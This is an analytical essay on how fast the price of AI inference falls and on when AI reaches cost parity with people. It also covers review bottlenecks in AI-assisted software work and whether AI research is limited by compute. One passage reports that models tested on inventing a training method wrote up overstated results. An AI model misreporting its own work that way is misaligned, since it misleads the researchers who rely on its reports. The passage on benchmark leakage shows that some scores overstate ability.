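In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the fixed-performance price has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate comes from five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or puzzles) covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, Roodman fixes a score and finds the cheapest way to reach it at successive dates. The candidates include different models and different settings of one model, because a model that reasons for longer usually scores higher and costs more. The price changes only when a new model or setting reaches the score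 for less.

For example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. Epoch AI calculates that the price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far above the average rate.

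The average covers large differences, as Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report:

| Fixed-performance price | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Performance level just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years after a model first reached the level | 32% | 4.7-fold |

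Roodman and Bye suggest that the price decline slows because a company that alone offers a new level of performance can charge a premium only until competitors match it. Another plausible reason is that the first model to reach a score often does so at its most expensive setting, so the next model can easily reach it for less. Either way, prices fall more slowly the longer AI has been able to do a task, and a forecaster who applies the 13-fold average to work that AI has done for years will be too optimistic.

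By the same comparison, the price of AI has fallen about four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. But sequencing's average includes many slow years, and in its fastest single year its price fell faster than AI's has on average.

### Subsidies and the cost of checking

Two readers of the summary raised objections that matter for any parity date. Nils Lehr asked how the figures account for AI companies' losses, since investors are in effect paying part of each customer's bill. This affects the current price more than the trend. A subsidy that covered a constant share of costs would not change the rate of decline. If companies instead charged twice their costs in 2023 and half their costs in 2026, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would correspond to an 8-fold yearly fall in cost, which is still very fast. The subsidy would matter more if it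 then ended, because prices would double at once.

The other reader, who posted as Mira, argued that a benchmark score leaves out most of what finished work costs: retries, supporting software and the person who approves the result. If AI's part of a job costs $100 and a person's check costs $20, a year at the 13-fold rate cuts the total from $120 to about $28. After another year the total is just under $21, and it can't go below $20 unless checking gets cheaper too, just as the fuel bill limits how far the cost of coal power can fall.

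Benchmarks are also easier than real work in that someone already knows the answers. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

### Slower estimates

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer for that model, then fitted this equation:

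log(price) = constant + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, log(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where another percentage point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Price observations |
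|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

A value below 1 means the price rose, so the software data are compatible with no progress. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that earlier models had beaten, the three estimates fell to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

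Epoch AI had earlier published price declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, since a reasoning model can have a lower price per token but use many more tokens. They also had more models, and no data from the first year or so of the market. They found a similar spread between levels of performance, with the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores falling 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

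*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a single capability scale built from many benchmarks, and finds that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 13-fold fall, by comparison, is a fall of 92%, but the two results measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including the many buyers who don't use the cheapest adequate model. It also measures the price per token, so it leaves out savings from models that solve a problem in fewer steps. Yet even the lowest price per token among the more capable models fell by only about 37% to 57% a year.

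Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. Zhu acknowledges that this result is too weak to contradict Epoch AI's, because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

Zhu's audit of the benchmarks is more worrying for every estimate of this kind. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test for leaks, six showed a pattern consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. If a cheap model was trained on the test questions, its score overstates its ability, and the price of that ability looks lower than it is. Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it roughly halved the measured fall in price under two of the three statistical treatments.

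### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices about threefold each year. They based this estimate only on open-weight models, which any firm can download and offer, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2. Prices for all models fell 5.3-fold a year, so shrinking profit margins would account for the remaining factor of about 1.15.

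The same division for contest mathematics gives 3.3 for algorithms but 2.5 for margins. The algorithm estimates are close, though their intervals are wide. They also depend on which models are included. Among all the open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, hardware improvements alone could explain the whole price decline. Newer hardware data would change little, since Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023.

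Price cuts from competition stop once sellers reach the competitive price, as the LessWrong post *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out, while innovation could continue for longer. "Algorithms" is a broad label that includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Some of the saving comes from moving costs from inference to training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can make inference about ten times cheaper by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. This is worthwhile for a model with many users, but it lowers the price of inference by more than it lowers the total cost of AI.

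### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

While the price of a given level of performance fell, the cost of running the best available model on the three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. This range is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the best result costs ten times as much.

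About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. Performance on the logit scale rose by 1.30 a year before adjusting for cost and by 0.68 a year after. The share was much smaller for mathematics and software.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) restates his argument and replies to it. Recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward correct answers. Ord claims that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning well, so users get the benefit only if they pay for the extra tokens. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each use of the model adds its own inference cost.

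Ord supports this with two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is about half the first, matching the first would take two hundredfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times more.

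Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning produces much of the gain but disputes that the cost stays high. Ord's related analysis of cost trends used only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how much the cost of matching them later fell. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost was still about a third as much, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure fragile, because the charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes and better training methods can steepen the slope.

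The same reply gives reasons prices might fall more slowly in future. There is probably a minimum size below which a model can't carry out long, varied tasks, however its developers train it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Ord and Epoch AI largely describe different customers. Suppose a laboratory spends $10,000 a year on AI. If it repeats the same analyses and their price falls fivefold a year, it will be paying $400 a year after two years. If it always wants the best available answer and the frontier price triples each year, the same number of analyses will cost $90,000 a year by then. Routine parts of research resemble the first case, while attempts at problems that no earlier model could solve resemble the second. Such attempts are a larger part of research than of most other work.

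### What would count as production?

All of these series plot price against date, so they are time trends, and they are irregular because the rate of price change varies within each performance level. Nobody appears to have published a fit of Wright's law to AI prices. A fit would need a measure of cumulative production, and there are several candidates.

The number of tokens generated is the closest match to the number of aircraft built, but there is no complete public count, and a token from a small model isn't the same product as one from a large model. Spending is easier to find in company accounts, although it depends on the price that the curve is meant to predict. Counting trained models would give a tiny model the same weight as the best one. Novikov compares an engineer planning the training of a language model to a user of Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". Those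 are the tokens a model learns from, and they improve the model's performance, not its price.

Without a fit, Sahal's identity gives the learning rate that each candidate would imply if everything grew steadily. In the table, the growth in chip sales comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the growth in compute spending from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the growth in agent capacity from Li.

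| Stand-in for production | Growth per year | Implied learning rate, 13-fold price fall | Implied learning rate, 5-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 86% | 70% |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 80% | 64% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 72% | 55% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 69% | 52% |

Even the lowest of these exceeds the 47% measured for hard disks. In line with Nordhaus's critique, this is probably because much of the fall comes from research on algorithms and from better chips rather than from production itself.

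Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts once growth slows. Suppose chip sales are the right measure of experience and their growth drops from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Wright's law would then predict that AI prices fall about 3-fold a year, while the time trend would still predict 13-fold. A thousandfold gap between the cost of AI and the cost of people would take 6.1 years to close under Wright's law and 2.7 years under the time trend.

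Zhu's data give a more direct reason to doubt that selling AI makes it cheaper in Wright's sense. Wright's aeroplanes got cheaper while their design stayed much the same, but the posted price of a given AI model fell by only about 7% a year, however many tokens it generated. Nearly all of the price decline at constant capability came from new models, and it came in jumps. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when two small versions of GPT-5 did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Some learning may be hidden, because a seller's costs can fall while its posted price stays the same, but the pattern looks more like new products replacing old ones than a factory improving one design.

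The slowdown in price declines within each performance level fits Wright's law better. When a model first reaches a score, the world has produced very little work at that level, so cumulative production doubles quickly at first and the price should fall fast, then more slowly. But prices would follow the same pattern if premiums were vanishing, and the price data can't distinguish the two explanations.

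If new models drive the decline, the relevant experience is probably research and training, which has also grown quickly. Tadepalli cites data showing that headcount at AI laboratories has risen by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. A laboratory with 5,000 staff that kept growing at that rate would employ about 400,000 people after five years. As with Moore's law, the smooth part of the curve may depend on an increase in effort that cannot continue unless AI systems take over enough of the research.

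### How wide the error bars should be

The error formula from the solar hindcasts includes the factor τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years forecast ahead and m is the number of yearly price changes on record. For a five-year forecast, the factor is about 13.3 for AI, which has three yearly changes on record, and about 5.6 for solar, which has forty. The standard deviation of the error in log price grows with the square root of this factor, so at equal volatility it is about 1.5 times as large for AI as for a product with solar's record.

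Measuring prices every week would not make the estimated slope much more precise. If shocks to the price are permanent, as the formula assumes, the precision of the slope depends almost entirely on how many years the data cover.

The formula also needs a volatility, and three years of data are too few to estimate one. The table therefore uses volatilities from other products, again with an autocorrelation of 0.19. Each entry is one standard deviation for a five-year forecast, given as a factor by which to multiply or divide the forecast.

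| Volatility borrowed from | Three yearly changes | Forty yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules (0.145) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| DRAM (0.383) | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| DNA sequencing (0.83) | 35 | 10 |

AI prices fall in jumps when new models appear, so solar's volatility is almost certainly too low for AI. DRAM's may be reasonable, but nobody can yet rule out volatility like sequencing's.

Disagreement about the trend adds more uncertainty than most of these bands show. Over five years, a task becomes about 370,000 times cheaper if its price falls 13-fold a year and about 3,100 times cheaper if it falls fivefold a year, so the central forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 120. The formula can't account for this difference because it treats past prices as agreed.

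In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by combining separate trends for hardware and algorithms. They multiply a hardware improvement of about 1.5-fold a year by an algorithmic improvement of about threefold, and round the result down to a fourfold yearly fall in the compute cost of a fixed workload. They leave out competition and further savings in how companies serve their models. If the trend lasts ten years, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000. The hardware trend is backed by decades of data, but the algorithm trend for inference is backed by only a few years, so the ten-year figure is more an illustration than a forecast.

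### Working out a parity date

If AI can already do a task but costs more than people do, the time to cost parity is

years to parity = log(AI cost / human cost) / log(yearly fall)

If an AI costs 1,000 times as much as a person and its price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost the same as the person after log(1,000) / log(13), or 2.7 years. At the 4.7-fold yearly rate for work that AI has been able to do for two years, this takes 4.5 years. The table adds the slower estimates and other starting gaps, with human wages held constant.

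| Yearly fall | AI costs 10 times as much | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman, average) | 0.9 years | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two-year-old levels) | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 7.4 years |
| 4-fold (Genewein and colleagues) | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 40% (Zhu, if a task always takes the same number of tokens) | 4.5 years | 13.5 years | 23 years |

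The price of a task that AI has only just learned to do should fall at close to 75-fold a year at first, then more slowly. If the rate declines steadily to 4.7-fold over two years and stays there, a thousandfold gap closes in about 2.7 years, the same as at a constant 13-fold a year. The slowdown matters more for larger gaps. A 100,000-fold gap takes over 5.5 years to close, compared with 4.5 at the constant rate.

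Because prices fall so fast, a large error in the forecast price causes only a small error in the forecast date. If prices are as volatile as DRAM's and the trend is estimated from three yearly changes, one standard deviation for a forecast 2.7 years ahead is a factor of about 2.7 in price, but less than five months in time. Choosing the wrong row of the table is a much bigger risk.

The cost of checking AI's answers delays price parity only slightly, unless it is close to the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose a person would do a task for $100, AI does it for $100,000, and checking AI's answer costs $20. AI's price then has to fall to $80 rather than $100, which delays parity by about a month at the 13-fold rate. If checking costs $100, AI can't become cheaper than the person, even if AI itself is free.

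None of this works for a task that no model can do at any price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a measure that makes the reason clear:

expected cost of a correct answer = cost per attempt / probability of success

If a model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts, a correct answer costs $1,000 on average, provided someone can recognise it. As the probability of success approaches zero, this cost grows without limit. At zero, there is no price to put into the parity formula, and making attempts a thousand times cheaper would not help, because the model would still never produce a correct answer.

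Price trends for tasks that AI already does cannot predict when it will first do a new one. Each benchmark series begins when a model first reaches the score, so the data contain no information about how long a first success will take. A cost curve can only estimate how long the task will take to become affordable after that. In an example from Epoch AI, the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price then falls tenfold a year, the job costs $500 two years later, whether the first success comes in 2027 or 2040.

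## Software and AI research: review limits one, compute the other

Prices can't predict when AI will first do a new task, but in software we can extend another trend, the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon will usually complete a fix that takes a person ten minutes and usually fail at a job that takes a person a week.

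METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew just over threefold a year. It revised its tests in January 2026, and the post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026. Anthropic, which developed the model, says this was near the longest horizon METR could measure without new tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, so the tests probably can't show whether the trend has continued.

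The faster pace may not last. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, including time horizons, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and spending on it can no longer grow faster than the rest.

An AI with a long horizon also isn't necessarily cheaper than a person. METR has introduced an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as a way to calculate when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. Neither horizon measures what happens to the code after AI has written it.

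### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

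The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase AI caused by comparing the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time. It could have come from better models, AI review tools, or something unrelated to AI, so the total effect of AI is between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

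The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

These results are much better than those of an earlier METR trial, in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the same developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. More recent data from METR (2026) suggest that newer models speed developers up. The company was also a favourable case, with modern tools and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories, but by only about 12% in those created before 2022, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

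The company put no limit on how many tokens its developers could use. Spending on its main AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same nine months, so by a rough calculation, AI spending per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19. The price of a given level of coding ability was probably falling, but developers gave AI far more to do.

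If the extra spending caused the whole rise in output, 10% more spending produced about 1.7% more pull requests. The true response was probably somewhat different, because some of the money replaced spending on another AI tool that the company dropped. Still, output was far from compute-limited, since 10% more developers with the same tools would presumably have written nearly 10% more pull requests.

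### Reviewers could not keep up

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company closed most of the gap by assigning reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
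| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Multiplying the growth in pull requests by the fall in the share with comments gives about a 1.7-fold rise in the number that got a written human comment. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so careful human review apparently increased only because more people were doing it.

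AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the delay came from busy reviewers rather than worse code.

Review was clearly the scarce step, but the company still reached its target. Most pull requests still got merged, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain. If automated reviews are good enough, the company has replaced scarce human attention with compute, and software development could become more compute-limited than it looks. If they aren't, the missed defects and maintenance problems will show up later.

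### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple calculation shows what this gap could mean. If coding originally took 36% of the work needed for a release and nothing else got faster, making coding 2.8 times as fast would give 30% more releases. Making it instantaneous would give only 56% more, because the other 64% of the work would remain.

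Review is the best-documented part of that remaining work. Developers also have to test a product as a whole, and someone has to decide what to build. But some of the gap may come from code that was never meant for release. Kwa describes colleagues who used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. A survey by METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly, even if those tasks wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing.

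Review limits how fast a team can responsibly merge code, but it is not the only limit on getting software to users, because faster review would not make people download more of it.

### How well can researchers replace compute?

A programmer can often test a change in minutes. An AI researcher testing a new training method has to train models with and without it, and the result may not hold for larger models. AI research therefore needs compute for experiments as well as for the AI tools that researchers use.

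Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace this compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. This leads to an equation they could estimate:

log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

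Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. σ is large if laboratories use much more compute per person when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which means that a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages would lead laboratories to use about 380 times as much compute per person. If laboratories can replace people with compute this easily, they should also be able to do the reverse, and many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

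The other version of the formula counts experiments instead of operations. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training runs, so the number a laboratory can do is proportional to

research compute / training compute

Training runs grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became much cheaper. Laboratories still paid for the experiments, as we would expect if researchers could not substitute for them. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

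The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on both. The growing share for compute looks like substitution, because laboratories bought more of it as its price fell. The growing share for frontier experiments looks like dependence, because laboratories spent more on them even as their price rose.

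I would put little weight on either number, especially the negative one. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu have since examined the same split using stock-market filings from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration, and say that developing a model costs much more than that run alone.

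Davidson's argument turns on how large an experiment has to be.

### The case that compute binds late

Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought answers an objection from Epoch AI. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If the same elasticity held for AI research, with equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited AI researchers working with today's chips could make software progress only about six times as fast.

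Davidson's main reply is that compute matters because it is used to run experiments, and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. Davidson also responds to the objection that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

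He also expects better researchers to matter more than additional ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best. And laboratories can improve AI in several ways, some of which need few large experiments, so a shortage of compute would limit progress only if it held back all of them.

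Davidson concludes that the exponent s in the substitution formula is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could add the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

How early compute limits progress depends heavily on s. With 1,000 times the research labour and the same compute, progress would be about 10 times as fast at s = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at s = 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be about 20 times as fast at s = −0.2 and 316 times as fast at s = 0.

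The argument's weakest claim is that algorithmic progress did not slow. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions can alter estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, so a slowdown could be hard to see. Much of the measured progress may also come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms came from growing compute, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not expect the same gains.

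### What happens if compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Its model therefore rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone.

The model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. The algorithms improve as laboratories spend more compute on experiments, but each improvement may make the next one harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the quality of algorithms eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to it. Training compute and algorithms then both follow the growth of compute, and so does the horizon:

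future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

For example, if the horizon doubles every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double every 14 months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which would take about two years at the old rate and four at the new one.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same training methods. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data. The line flattened slightly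 at the top, and they don't consider the test decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given date, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

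Adding human researchers to the model changes little if hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible because the same investment pays for both. But if AI systems take over much of the research, research labour could keep growing without more hiring, and the forecast delays would be too long.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Progress has already been faster than the trend behind that forecast. On that trend, the horizon doubles every seven months and reaches one month in 2029, so it should pass 16 hours in 2027. Mythos Preview had already passed 16 hours by the first half of 2026. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have sped up too.

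For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

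Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis handles the benchmark scores, and including models from other developers reduced the main estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be strong evidence against a compute limit if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks.

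Training compute is also only part of the compute that a laboratory uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

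The table shows what it implies for a laboratory whose inputs both start at 1.

| Research labour | R&D compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.7 |

If compute is fixed, AI would have to make research labour 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If R&D compute also doubles, doubling labour productivity is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% estimate of AI's share of the acceleration by the remaining 55% would reduce it to 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

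This distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress counts towards the threshold only if AI automation, rather than faster growth in compute, is a plausible cause. Cotra reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

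Evidence on research labour is no more exact. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that this made researchers only about 2.5 times as productive, because coding is about half of their work and AI helps less with the most important code. If much of the new code is long-winded or barely useful, the gain could be below twofold. The median employee in an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises questions about the survey's exact wording and how long people spent answering.

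A small experiment avoids some of these problems by fixing the task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But speeding up a script resembles ordinary software work more than most parts of AI research do, because participants can quickly measure how much each attempt helped.

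### Google's steady trend and a test of invention

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, but the new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

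Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady, as chipmakers needed more researchers to maintain Moore's law. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company's chief has reasons to sound optimistic.

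In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI can come up with research ideas by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. This was a single task, and a larger budget might have helped, but a lack of good ideas seems to have limited the models more than a lack of compute.

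In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an account that fits most of this evidence. He wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Yet he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if finding better algorithms takes a great deal of compute, which would also explain how progress could speed up without larger training runs.

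### Is AI research compute-limited?

In Greenblatt's formula, 10% more R&D compute speeds up progress by 4.4%, and 10% more research labour speeds it up by 5.4%. If people did all the research, they would matter slightly more than compute. But AI systems now supply some of the labour, and they need compute too. If their work adds to that of people, compute matters more once AI supplies about 9% of the labour. If AI instead makes each researcher more productive, hiring more people still brings most of the benefit, and the balance is less clear.

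The exponents are Greenblatt's rough judgement, and slightly different values would change the answer. Compute is plausibly now the main limit on AI research at the leading laboratories, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The case for a compute limit is stronger there than in ordinary software, where a company with unlimited access to AI tools ran short of reviewers.

A price curve would have predicted neither outcome. For software, it would have correctly suggested that AI could write code for much less than a developer's wage. But it would not have predicted that the company's AI spending per pull request would rise about tenfold, or that reviewers would fall behind, because the price of writing code doesn't include the work of checking it.

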